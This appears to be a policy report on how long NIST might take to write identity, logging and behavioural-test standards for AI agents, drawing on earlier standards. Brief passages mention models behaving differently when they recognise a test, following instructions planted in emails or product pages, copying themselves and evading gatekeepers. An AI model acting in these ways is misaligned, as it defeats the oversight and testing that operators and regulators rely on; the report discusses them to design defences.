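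The IETF has no fixed timetable. Christian Huitema, an internet engineer, studied a random sample of its documents from 2018 and found that the average one took three years and four months from first draft to publication (RFC 8963). The working group spent two years and ten months of that discussing and revising it. The signing method that Web Bot Auth uses took much longer, from a first draft in 2013 to adoption by a working group in 2020 and publication by the IETF in February 2024. At the average pace, the Web Bot Auth draft, which dates from 2025, would become a standard in 2028.

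NIST's times vary more, because it publishes everything from blog posts to mandatory federal standards. Its Cybersecurity Framework, which mostly organised existing standards, took exactly one year, from a presidential order in February 2013 to publication in February 2014. The latest edition of its digital identity guidelines took about five years from the first call for comments in June 2020. In that time NIST produced two full drafts and worked through about 6,000 comments.

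### Post-quantum cryptography, 2016 to 2024

A large quantum computer could break the public-key encryption that most of the internet relies on. In April 2016 NIST published a report on the problem, and on 20 December it asked cryptographers for replacements. Researchers submitted 82 proposals, of which NIST accepted 69 as complete. It cut the field to 26 in January 2019, then to seven finalists and eight alternates in July 2020. In July 2022 it chose four algorithms, and on 13 August 2024 it published standards for three of them. It deferred the fourth, Falcon, to a separate document.

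| Phase | Dates | Months |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers prepare proposals | December 2016 to November 2017 | 11 |
| Public evaluation in three rounds | November 2017 to July 2022 | 55 |
| NIST writes drafts | July 2022 to August 2023 | 14 |
| Comments, revision and approval | August 2023 to August 2024 | 12 |

Evaluation took 55 of the 92 months, which gave researchers time to find serious flaws in two candidates. In February 2022 the cryptographer Ward Beullens showed that a laptop could break one version of Rainbow, a finalist, in a weekend. That July, Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru broke a version of SIKE, which NIST had just advanced to a further round, in about an hour on a single processor core. Both designs had survived more than four years of public scrutiny, so a faster competition could have put either of them into a federal standard.

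Some companies adopted the leading design before the standard was final. Google's Chrome browser began using a draft version by default in April 2024 and had to replace it in November because the final standard was incompatible. Google can update its browser and many of the servers it talks to within weeks, but a firm whose agents come from five vendors could find the same change much harder. After the standard was published, makers still had to put their modules through FIPS 140 validation before buyers could get a certified product.

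### The European standards for the AI Act

The European Commission asked CEN and CENELEC for standards on 22 May 2023, with a deadline of 30 April 2025. The subjects included risk management, record keeping, human oversight, accuracy and cybersecurity. The request came a year before the EU adopted the AI Act, so committees began writing requirements while the law's text was still changing.

They also could not simply copy international standards. ISO/IEC 42001 requires an organisation to manage risks to its own objectives as well as risks to others, whereas the Act is about risks to people's health, safety and fundamental rights. Experts from many countries had to agree on questions such as what adequate human oversight of a recruitment system requires.

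The deadline slipped to August 2025, and by April of that year CEN and CENELEC expected the work to continue into 2026. On 30 October 2025, a draft on quality management became the first to reach public enquiry. That month the two bodies also adopted emergency measures. A small group would finish the most delayed drafts, and a standard that passed its enquiry vote could be published without a second vote. They now aimed to have the main standards available by the end of 2026, about 43 months after the request. Even then, a standard gives a company a presumption of conformity only after the Commission has assessed it and published a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal.

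Most duties for high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed a delay, partly because the standards were not ready. The resulting law took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the original date, according to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). It moved the duties to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover. Companies that had prepared for August 2026 learned only shortly before the deadline that the delay was law. The EU had set a compliance date before anyone knew how long the technical work would take, and the Stop Rogue AI Act would do something similar on a smaller scale.

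### The record of NIST's agent initiative

When NIST launched the AI Agent Standards Initiative on 17 February 2026, it promised "research, guidelines, and further deliverables" in the months ahead but gave no dates. *AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026) adds that the agency would analyse gaps in existing standards, reduce barriers to open protocols, and develop security evaluations that consumers could use to compare agents. Two consultations were already open. NIST had published its *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) on 8 January, with comments due by 9 March, and the identity concept paper followed in February.

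| Promised | Delivered by early December | Still pending |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary guidelines on agents | October practices on incidents, mainly for developers | Guidelines on securing deployed agents |
| Identity research | A post in August and ten tenets in October | Demonstrations and the practice guide |
| Security evaluations | Hijacking results for 13 models | A regular comparison that buyers can use |
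| Support for open protocols | Consultation and planned research funding | An agreed set of protocols |

Even the October practices may not belong in the middle column. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* reports that NIST presented them as progress on the White House's July 2025 AI Action Plan. The documents planned in the incident-response road map are also still pending.

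Within days of the launch, Gary Phipps of Helmet Security, a start-up that sells security for agents, complained about the pace. He said NIST had taken roughly two years over its AI Risk Management Framework while generative AI transformed the field, and was now offering "more RFIs [requests for information], more listening sessions, more convening" (PYMNTS, *Washington Moves to Set Rules for AI That Acts on Its Own*, 2026). FedScoop's *Federal agencies would use NIST’s AI guidelines under bipartisan House bill* reports that after those two years, a task force in the House of Representatives still concluded that the framework "is not a standards document".

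Phipps's prediction was largely right. Ten months on, the initiative has produced useful principles and some measurements, but no finished specification or validated test method for deployed agents. However, NIST had promised to support industry-led standards, so it would be unfair to count every missing standard as a broken promise.

NIST also had good reason to consult. In its identity paper, it asked how organisations were using agents and what new problems they had met (NIST, 2026), and it would have struggled to write sensible requirements without knowing this. Consultation also lets companies object to an unworkable rule before it reaches purchasing contracts, as the law firm Pillsbury (2026) pointed out to its financial-sector clients. Outsiders can also find faults that the organisers have missed, as happened in the post-quantum competition.

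Most of the delay came outside the comment period. NIST published the tenets 264 days after the identity paper, and the comment period took up 56 of those days. NIST spent part of the remaining time reading more than 600 responses. Shortening the comment period to a month would have saved less than four weeks, while a larger staff, or a first draft of the tenets in the original paper, might have saved more.

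In March, a law firm predicted on Mondaq that sector-specific guidance would begin to appear by the end of 2026 and that regulators would incorporate it in 2027. The record so far offers little support for the 2026 date. The firm also warned that lawyers cite NIST guidance in negligence cases as evidence of reasonable care. The first guidance can therefore carry legal weight years before anyone has a validated way to test whether a company has followed it.

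### Faster routes and what they give up

A profile takes an existing standard and specifies which parts to use and with which settings. For example, an identity profile for agents could require OAuth tokens that expire within ten minutes and work for only one recipient. This avoids having to invent and debug a new protocol, but a profile can't supply something the original lacks, such as a delegation chain that unrelated companies can check.

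Profiles can be slow too. In August 2025 NIST proposed "overlays", which adapt its catalogue of security controls to five kinds of AI use, including single agents and groups of agents. It released an outline for predictive AI in January 2026. NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS* lists no draft overlay for agents, and its only later announcement, on 20 October, is that the project was renamed.

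A publicly available specification (PAS) is a document that ISO can publish with less agreement than a full standard needs. It normally lasts three years and can be extended once, after which ISO must either convert it into a full standard or withdraw it. Under a related procedure, ISO and IEC can put a specification from an approved outside body directly to a vote of national members. SPDX, one of the formats for software bills of materials, became ISO/IEC 5962 this way in August 2021, little more than a year after the release of version 2.2. The national members had little chance to redesign it. When the SPDX project released version 3.0 in April 2024, the ISO/IEC standard still described version 2.2.1.

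Open-source protocols are faster still, because developers can publish a specification with working code and correct both as people use them. MCP had four dated versions between November 2024 and November 2025. The second added authorisation rules in March 2025, and the third changed them in June, so a company that had built its product to the March rules needed to revise it after three months. The maintainers' own products also influence what they fix first, and an operator like the supplier, who uses none of those products, may have no say.

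NIST began publishing zero drafts as a pilot in 2025. They could save a committee several months of drafting, but the standard would still have to go through votes and translation. Nobody outside NIST has agreed to a zero draft, and a committee may rewrite it. Standards groups also compete for the people who would do that work. Flanagan writes that new AI groups and specifications seem to appear almost weekly, and names eight standards bodies or consortia involved.

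Operators can use interim guidance with a review date right away, and they know when to expect a replacement. Because the guidance may change, it suits settings that are easy to update, such as a token's lifetime, better than a record format built into hundreds of products. A Senate bill reproduced on congress.wiki would use this approach for AI assurance, with voluntary guidelines within a year of enactment and a review at least every two years.

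### A one-year schedule

The schedule below is the author's estimate of what NIST could do in the year the Stop Rogue AI Act would allow. NIST has published no such plan. The schedule assumes that money and staff are available from the first day and that NIST reuses the comments it already has.

| Month | Inventory fields and log contents | Identity profile | Test methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Collect existing formats | Choose the base standards | List the decisions that tests should inform |
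| 2 | Agree first fields with toolmakers | Turn the tenets into settings | Define measurands for revocation and rule-breaking |
| 3 | Publish drafts for 45 days of comment | Write the draft | Write the revocation procedure |
| 4 | Sort the comments | Publish the draft for 60 days of comment | Try the procedure in one laboratory |
| 5 | Merge lists from several scanners | Set up products from several vendors | Write behavioural tasks |
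| 6 | Publish second drafts | Sort the comments | Ask people to solve the tasks |
| 7 | Begin trials at two agencies | Test the products together | Send the revocation procedure to three laboratories |
| 8 | Continue the trials | Correct the profile | Compare the laboratories' results |
| 9 | Correct fields that users misread | Publish a second draft | Try the behavioural tasks on two agents |
| 10 | Edit the final text | Sort the comments | Repair faulty tasks |
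| 11 | Legal and departmental review | Legal and departmental review | Review both methods |
| 12 | Publish version 1 | Publish version 1 for use inside one organisation | Publish the revocation test for trial use and the behavioural test as a draft |

The inventory fields and log contents have the best chance, because bills of materials and tracing formats already supply many of them. Most of the remaining work is agreeing on names and meanings, and adding a field can usually correct a mistake. The identity profile has perhaps an even chance. NIST took almost nine months to go from its concept paper to ten principles, and a profile must be precise enough for two vendors' products to work together. Delegation between unrelated companies would have to wait for a later version, so the supplier would gain less than the firm in the first year.

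Time to revoke is easier to measure than behaviour because the tester controls the credential and can see when each service refuses it. Three laboratories could probably produce a method good enough for trial use within a year. A validated behavioural test would need about another 15 months, which puts it around month 27. A comparison between laboratories would take four of those months, finding and removing the causes of disagreement and repeating the comparison would take six, and comments and publication would take five. Accrediting laboratories and issuing the first certificates could easily take another year. If the bill became law at the end of the present Congress, the behavioural test would be ready in spring 2029 and certification in 2030.

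NIST could still meet the bill's deadline with guidelines alone, so sponsors who want more than first guidance should set a separate date for each stage. The AI Cyber Defense Act, introduced in October, has a drafting flaw. According to MeriTalk's *Bipartisan Bill Would Task NIST With AI Cyber Defense Standards*, the act would require NIST to publish its standards for protecting models within a year of establishing them, but it sets no deadline for developing them.

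### Agents will change in the meantime

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) found that the length of software task that leading models complete half the time had doubled every 89 days since 2024. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gave a slower figure of 4.2 months, for tasks that models complete 80% of the time. If such a trend continued, task length would grow over *m* months by a factor of

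2^(*m*/*d*),

where *d* is the doubling time in months. With AISI's figure, the factor is about 7 during the bill's one year and about 86 by month 27. METR's faster rate gives about 17 for the first year alone. These are extrapolations from tests that consist mostly of software tasks, and METR considers its measurements unreliable above 16 hours, so nobody can be confident that the trend will hold.

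This growth hardly affects an inventory, because an agent needs an owner and an expiry date whether it works for an hour or a week. It also has fairly little effect on what logs should contain, although longer tasks produce more entries and more sub-agents to trace. Behavioural tests are much more likely to become outdated. Tasks that challenge an agent in month 5 may be trivial for its successor in month 27, and may give the successor no opportunity to break the rules in ways the earlier agent couldn't.

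NIST could reduce this problem by standardising the measurand, scoring and reporting separately from the tasks. A laboratory would then replace some tasks every three months and keep others for comparison, without reopening the whole standard. People would still have to solve the new tasks, and several laboratories would have to try them, before they were put into use. If these checks took more than three months, laboratories would be running unchecked tasks.

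## What earlier standards teach, and where the comparison fails

Josh Gottheimer argues for the Stop Rogue AI Act by comparing agents with cars. He said in September that people in the United States can't drive without a licence plate and insurance, and that his bill "puts a driver's license on every AI agent" operating there, according to IANS. A plate identifies a car, a licence attests to a driver's competence and insurance pays for damage. A standard for agents could provide most of the identification and part of the assurance of competence, but it couldn't pay for damage.

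### Plate, licence and insurance

The police can use a plate number to find out who registered a car, but not who is driving it or how well. A signed request or token works similarly for an agent. The supplier in the printer example could learn more from a token than the police learn from a plate, because the token also states what the assistant may buy.

A driver's licence shows that its holder once passed a test. An equivalent for agents needs a validated test of behaviour, which NIST could probably not finish within the bill's one year. Gottheimer told CBS News in *N.J. Rep. Josh Gottheimer calls for artificial intelligence guardrails with bipartisan bill* that the government should test new models before their release. His separate bill for that, the American AI Security Act, was introduced on 10 November. It would give the National Security Agency 30 days, with a possible 30 more, to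 examine a powerful model, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. Developers would generally have to carry out the agency's recommendations, but could release the model if the government missed its deadline. The agency would check whether the model could help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological or radiological weapons, so a model could pass and still power an assistant that overspends.

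Car insurance compensates the person whose car you hit even if you have no money. State laws require drivers to buy it. A technical standard can't create that duty, but it can give insurers and courts reliable records for deciding who pays.

The bill's standards would therefore mostly provide a way to establish identity. Four earlier systems show how much difference identity or a published rule makes when strangers have to deal with each other.

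| System | Who had to comply | Who could refuse service | How people found evasion | Did behaviour change? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web certificates and logs | Issuers that wanted browsers to accept their certificates | Browsers, at every connection | Searches of public logs | Issuers made fewer errors, but fraudulent sites also got certificates |
| Signed caller identity | US phone companies, in stages from 2021 | The next company on the call's route | Complaints, and tracing calls back | Unclear |
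| Drone identification | US makers from 2022, pilots from 2023 | Nobody at take-off | Receivers nearby, or an investigation afterwards | Unknown |
| robots.txt | Nobody | The website, if it recognised the crawler | The website's own logs | Many crawlers obeyed, and others never read the file |

### Web certificates and their public logs

When a browser connects to a bank's website, the site presents a certificate, a signed statement that a particular key belongs to the bank's domain name. Companies called certificate authorities issue these certificates, and any of several hundred can normally issue one for any domain. In 2011 attackers broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch authority, and issued themselves a certificate for Google. Somebody used it to intercept traffic from about 300,000 internet addresses, mostly in Iran.

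Certificate Transparency, introduced in 2013, makes such certificates visible. The authority submits each certificate to public logs, which return signed promises to publish it, usually within 24 hours. Browsers refuse a certificate that lacks promises from several logs. As *Certificate Transparency with Privacy* (2017) explains, the bank, or a service working for it, searches the logs for certificates in the bank's name that the bank did not request, and has them revoked. *Aggregation-Based Certificate Transparency Gossip* (2018) notes that logging cannot prevent a false certificate but lets anyone detect one afterwards.

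In April 2018, Google's Chrome began to require logging for all new certificates, and Apple followed in October. No law required logging, but *How to Measure TLS, X.509 Certificates, and Web PKI* (2024) puts the combined market share of Chrome and Safari at over 90%, so a certificate authority whose certificates both browsers rejected could sell almost none.

Google had already used the logs to catch a large authority by then. In September 2015 it noticed a logged certificate for google.com that Symantec had issued without permission. Symantec at first reported 23 improper test certificates. After Google found more in the logs, Symantec counted another 164 for other organisations' domains and 2,458 for unregistered domains. Chrome stopped accepting Symantec's certificates altogether in October 2018.

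Certificate authorities' work improved over the same years. In *Tracking Certificate Misissuance in the Wild* (2018), Kumar and colleagues found that the share of certificates issued with errors had fallen sharply since 2012, to 0.02% in 2017. Most of these errors were mistakes in form, not fraud. A few large authorities with automated systems account for much of the improvement, so the logs explain only part of it.

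A correct certificate doesn't show that a website's operator is honest. By the end of 2020, 84% of phishing sites used encrypted connections with certificates, according to the Anti-Phishing Working Group, an industry coalition. The certificates were usually correct, because whoever registers a misspelled version of a bank's domain does control that domain.

Someone also has to check the logs. *Verifiable Light-Weight Monitoring for Certificate Transparency Logs* (2017) says that spotting false certificates quickly requires downloading the logs continuously, so most domain owners rely on monitoring services. *SoK* (2023), a survey of such systems, adds that these services can't guarantee they have fetched every certificate. In September 2025, Cloudflare learned that a Croatian authority, Fina, had issued 12 certificates for Cloudflare's internet address 1.1.1.1 without permission, the earliest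 19 months before. The certificates were in the public logs, and Cloudflare sells log monitoring, but its alerts had not covered that address.

### Signed caller identity

A caller can make a false number appear on the recipient's phone, much as an agent can present someone else's name to a website. The US addresses this with STIR/SHAKEN, a set of standards under which the phone company that puts a call on the network signs the caller's number and grades the call A, B or C. An A means the company knows its customer and has verified the customer's right to use the number, a B means it knows the customer but hasn't verified that right, and a C means it vouches for neither. The company that delivers the call checks the signature and can use the grade to decide whether to block the call or label it as spam.

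Congress mandated the system in 2019, and most large phone companies had to adopt it by 30 June 2021. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the telecoms regulator, later extended the requirement to smaller companies, those that bring foreign calls into the country and those in the middle of a call's route. Companies must also refuse calls from any provider that has not filed, in an FCC database, a description of how it prevents illegal robocalls (automated or prerecorded calls). The FCC's *Call Authentication Trust Anchor* (2026) reports 10,872 such filings in April.

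Five years after the first deadline, many calls still arrive unsigned. TransNexus, which sells software to phone companies, reported that 54.8% of calls arrived signed in *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from August 2026* (2026). TNS (2026), another vendor, found that the seven largest phone companies signed about 85% of their traffic to other companies, while smaller ones signed about 20%. A call also loses its signature when it crosses an older, non-internet circuit, as *Secure and Efficient Out-of-band Call Metadata Transmission* (2025) explains, and *Robocalls* (2026) reports that robocallers have adapted to this.

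It is hard to tell whether unwanted calls rose or fell. *Spoofing Against Spoofing* (2023) reports a record 5.5 billion robocalls in October 2022, more than a year after the deadline. But YouMail, a call-blocking company, had estimated about 5.7 billion for October 2019, so the later figure doesn't show that signing made things worse. These counts also include calls that people want, such as pharmacy reminders.

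Complaint figures are more favourable. Robocall reports to the Federal Trade Commission fell from more than 3.4 million in its 2021 fiscal year to 1.1 million in 2024. The FCC separately received 906,622 informal complaints from 2020 to 2024, a significant decrease according to In Compliance's *FCC Releases Annual Robocall Report*. Call blocking and prosecutions also expanded in those years, and some people may have stopped complaining, so nobody can attribute the fall to signatures. Signing appears to have made calls easier to trace without stopping the robocall business.

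One reason is that robocallers obtained good grades. According to a comment that the FCC cites, 89.4% of calls from the ten companies that TransNexus considered the most prolific sources of robocalls carried an A. In January 2024, New Hampshire voters received calls that displayed a local political figure's number and used an imitation of President Biden's voice to discourage them from voting in the primary. Lingo Telecom had given the calls an A because its customer had certified that it was entitled to use the numbers. Lingo later paid a $1 million penalty.

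A grade helps a recipient only if unwanted calls receive it less often than wanted ones. Suppose that one call in ten is unwanted, and that 60% of wanted calls and 90% of unwanted calls carry an A. The share of A-grade calls that are unwanted is then

0.1 × 0.9 / (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.6) = 0.09 / 0.63 ≈ 14%.

In this example, a call with an A is more suspicious than the average call. The supplier would face the same problem if dishonest providers signed their agents' requests more diligently than honest providers did.

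Phone companies often know who is sending illegal calls. One firm told the FCC that 25 carriers accounted for 80% of the illegal calls it had analysed. Consumer advocates said other companies kept carrying one provider's scam calls even after repeated traces had led back to it. Another commenter pointed out that carriers earn money from call volume. In August 2025 the FCC removed more than 1,200 providers from its database. It now proposes that companies check the owners, addresses and regulatory history of every provider whose calls they accept, partly to keep expelled providers from returning under new names.

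### Drones that broadcast their identity

US drone owners must mark their aircraft with a registration number, but *Towards 6G with Connected Sky* (2021) points out that nobody can read a small sticker from the ground. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) therefore adopted a rule in January 2021 requiring most drones to broadcast an identity by radio in flight. The message gives a serial number or session code, the position and speed of the drone, and the location of the control station or take-off point. Anyone nearby with a suitable smartphone can receive it, but only the authorities can link the number to a registered owner.

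Pilots can buy a drone with Remote ID built in, attach a separate module, or fly without either at an FAA-approved site. Makers had to comply from September 2022 and pilots from September 2023. Modules were scarce, so the FAA held off enforcement until March 2024.

There appears to be no published national figure for compliance. The FAA could not calculate one from the broadcasts, because a drone that breaks the rule sends none. Someone would have to detect drones independently, with radar or cameras, and check how many were broadcasting. Receivers also miss part of the traffic, because they record only the stretch of a flight within their range. *Remote Identification Trajectory Coverage in Urban Air Mobility Applications* (2023) calculates how that stretch depends on the receivers' range and placement.

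A received message may also be false. The rule does not require drones to authenticate their broadcasts, according to *TBRD* (2025), which proposes a way to do so. *Remote ID Spoofing-Aware Trajectory Planning for Small Unmanned Aerial Systems* (2026) warns that an attacker could cause a collision by transmitting a false position. Pilots who obey the rule, meanwhile, reveal their location to anyone within range.

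Even an accurate broadcast is of little use if the people who receive it can't act on it. In June 2024 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, reported that the state and local police forces it contacted knew little about the system, and that the FAA had no timetable for giving them direct access to registration data. An agent standard could fail in the same way if it required operators to label their agents but the supplier had nobody to ask about a label.

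### robots.txt

Since 1994, websites have used a text file called robots.txt to ask crawlers, programs that collect web pages automatically, to stay away from all or part of a site. A crawler should read the file before it fetches anything else. When the IETF published the format as a proposed standard in 2022, it stated that the rules are not a form of access control.

Compliance with robots.txt varies widely among AI crawlers. In a six-month test, *Somesite I Used To Crawl* (2024) recorded visits from nine AI crawlers, of which seven obeyed the file. ByteDance's Bytespider read it but ignored it. Of 23 crawlers that fetch pages for other companies' AI assistants, 20 never requested the file, and only one both read and obeyed it.

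Kim, Bock and colleagues (2025), in *Scrapers selectively respect robots.txt directives*, studied 130 self-declared bots on their university's websites over 40 days. They varied the instructions in robots.txt and compared how the bots behaved. Bots were less likely to comply with stricter instructions, and AI search crawlers rarely checked the file.

A bot's name is easy to copy, so logs like these may attribute an impostor's visits to the company it imitates. In August 2025, Cloudflare publicly accused Perplexity, which runs an AI search service, of using crawlers disguised as ordinary browsers. Cloudflare had set up new, unlisted websites that barred all crawlers, asked Perplexity's service about them and received detailed answers. It removed Perplexity from its list of verified bots. Perplexity replied that Cloudflare had misidentified the traffic. Signed requests would have let Perplexity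 prove which visits were its own, but they would not have identified the disguised ones.

The companies that run AI assistants also dispute whether robots.txt applies to them. Google says its tools that fetch a page at a person's request generally ignore the file, because the person asked for the page. The printer assistant could claim the same exemption, so a standard for agents would have to settle whether a site's rules bind a program acting for a customer.

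### The cost of refusing

Browser makers could refuse bad certificates without much harm because honest websites can quickly get replacements, often for free. But a phone company that refuses a call loses revenue, and the call may be from someone's hospital. A news site that blocks every crawler disappears from search results.

The supplier will lose fewer sales by refusing unsigned orders as more agents become able to sign their requests. If only 20% of the agents that place orders can sign, refusing the rest loses the supplier 80% of its agent sales, but at 95% it loses 5%. Chrome had the same problem with Certificate Transparency. It started in 2015 by requiring it for a small, expensive class of certificates, and waited until almost five years after Certificate Transparency was published to require it for every new certificate. The supplier could similarly begin by requiring signatures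 only for orders above $500.

A drawback of strong gatekeepers is that they concentrate power in a few companies. A handful of browser makers now decide which certificate authorities can stay in business, and a few model providers or payment companies could gain similar power over agent developers.

### Copies, updates, open tasks, tests and hidden agents

Each car needs its own plate, but an operator can copy an agent a thousand times for almost nothing. Blycha and colleagues warn of unregistered agents that copy themselves, and cite an October post in which Anthropic's researchers wrote that models may be able to do so without a data centre. But copying a program doesn't automatically copy its authority. If the firm's signing key is in hardware that doesn't release it, a copy on another machine can't sign. A thousand copies that share the manager's $500 permission all draw on the same balance.

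This defence is much weaker against someone who creates new identities as well as new copies. Evasion is profitable as long as an identity earns more before anyone blocks it than a replacement costs. A fraudster who pays $100 for a registration and makes $300 from it will register again. The FCC proposes to change both figures by making it more expensive for a phone company to look legitimate and by catching offenders sooner. A registry of agents would have to do the same without pricing out small developers.

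Updates are a bigger problem for the licence than for the plate. A driver's skills change slowly, so a licence can last for years, while an agent may be running a different model next month. Certificate authorities have shown that identities can be renewed frequently. The maximum lifetime of a web certificate fell from 398 days to 200 in March 2026 and will fall to 47 in March 2029. Such short lifetimes are practical because software can check that an applicant controls a domain in seconds. Behavioural tests are much slower, and even validation under FIPS 140 can take longer than a model stays on the market.

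Agents also take open-ended tasks. A drone's message has a fixed set of fields, and face recognition testing could reduce accuracy to two main error rates, but an agent might look up a price one minute and sign a contract the next. Driving is open-ended too, and a driving test covers only a few streets. Examiners can rely on it because people who stop at one red light nearly always know to stop at others. Testers can't assume the same of a model, which may refuse an instruction planted in an email but follow the same instruction on a product page. The best solution is to narrow the task. The supplier's site can accept only a few types of request from agents, such as a price query or an order under $200, and a tester can examine each type thoroughly.

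A model may recognise a test and behave differently, as Volkswagen's diesel cars did. Software in about 11 million of them detected the conditions of an official emissions test and turned up the pollution controls. US regulators announced the fraud in 2015, after researchers measured emissions on the road and found them many times higher than in the laboratory. For agents, the equivalent of a road measurement is comparing the supplier's order records with the permissions that the firm issued. The parallel is imperfect because Volkswagen's engineers wrote the rule into the software, where investigators could eventually find it. A model may behave differently under test without any such line of code, and without anyone having intended it.

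Finally, agents can run where nobody is watching, for instance on a private computer with a downloaded model. To do anything in the outside world, they usually still need something that another party controls:

| Gatekeeper | What it can see and stop | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Issuer of credentials | Each new token, and the authority it carries | Stolen passwords and logged-in sessions |
| Payment company | The amount, the seller and the account | Harm that involves no payment |
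| Cloud host | The customer, the machines and their traffic | The purpose of the program, and agents hosted elsewhere |
| Model provider | The text sent to the model and its requests to use tools | Models that people run themselves |

An agent that uses its own model and stolen credentials and spends no money can avoid all four. The agents that broke into Hugging Face belonged to a model provider, so the company best placed to stop them was also running them. Like phone companies, gatekeepers may also be reluctant to act, because hosts and model providers usually earn more when agents do more. But most businesses want their agents to buy, sell and log in through ordinary channels, so these gatekeepers cover the printer assistant well. They are poor protection against a determined intruder, so the supplier needs its own defences whatever the standard requires.

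### What transfers to identity, logging and behavioural tests

The precedents are most useful for identity. A standard should let the recipient check a credential at the moment of use and automatically refuse the request if the check fails, as browsers do. It should also hold issuers responsible for the claims they sign. A provider that vouches for a customer's authority without checking it, as Lingo did, should lose the ability to vouch for anyone. Every gateway has to pass the credential on intact, because otherwise the supplier can't distinguish a dishonest agent from an honest one whose signature was lost. Drone identification is a poor model here, since an agent has no reason to announce its owner to everyone it passes. It can show its credential to the supplier alone, and only when it places an order.

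The lesson from certificate logging applies more to agents' credentials than to their actions. A public log of the companies that may issue credentials for agents in the firm's name would let the firm discover an issuer it had never authorised. The firm would have to watch the log for every name it uses, or it could miss a false issuer, as Cloudflare did. A 24-hour delay in publication is acceptable for this purpose, but not for catching an agent exceeding its limits. The log of actions should stay private, because publishing every order would expose the firm's business.

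Behavioural tests gain the least from earlier standards, because none of the four systems certifies how its users behave. The method of the robots.txt studies does carry over. They set a rule, changed it and recorded what happened in ordinary traffic. The supplier could do the same by allowing agents one price query a minute on some pages and ten on others, and counting violations of each limit.

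NIST could test its own standards in a similar way. The phone system's results are hard to interpret partly because large companies adopted signing at about the same time, alongside several other measures. If some federal agencies, chosen at random, adopted an identity profile for agents six months before others, NIST could compare the number of unauthorised actions in the two groups. It would have to count those actions from records both groups already kept, such as suppliers' order books. Otherwise the agencies with the new standard might appear to have more unauthorised actions only because they were better at finding them.
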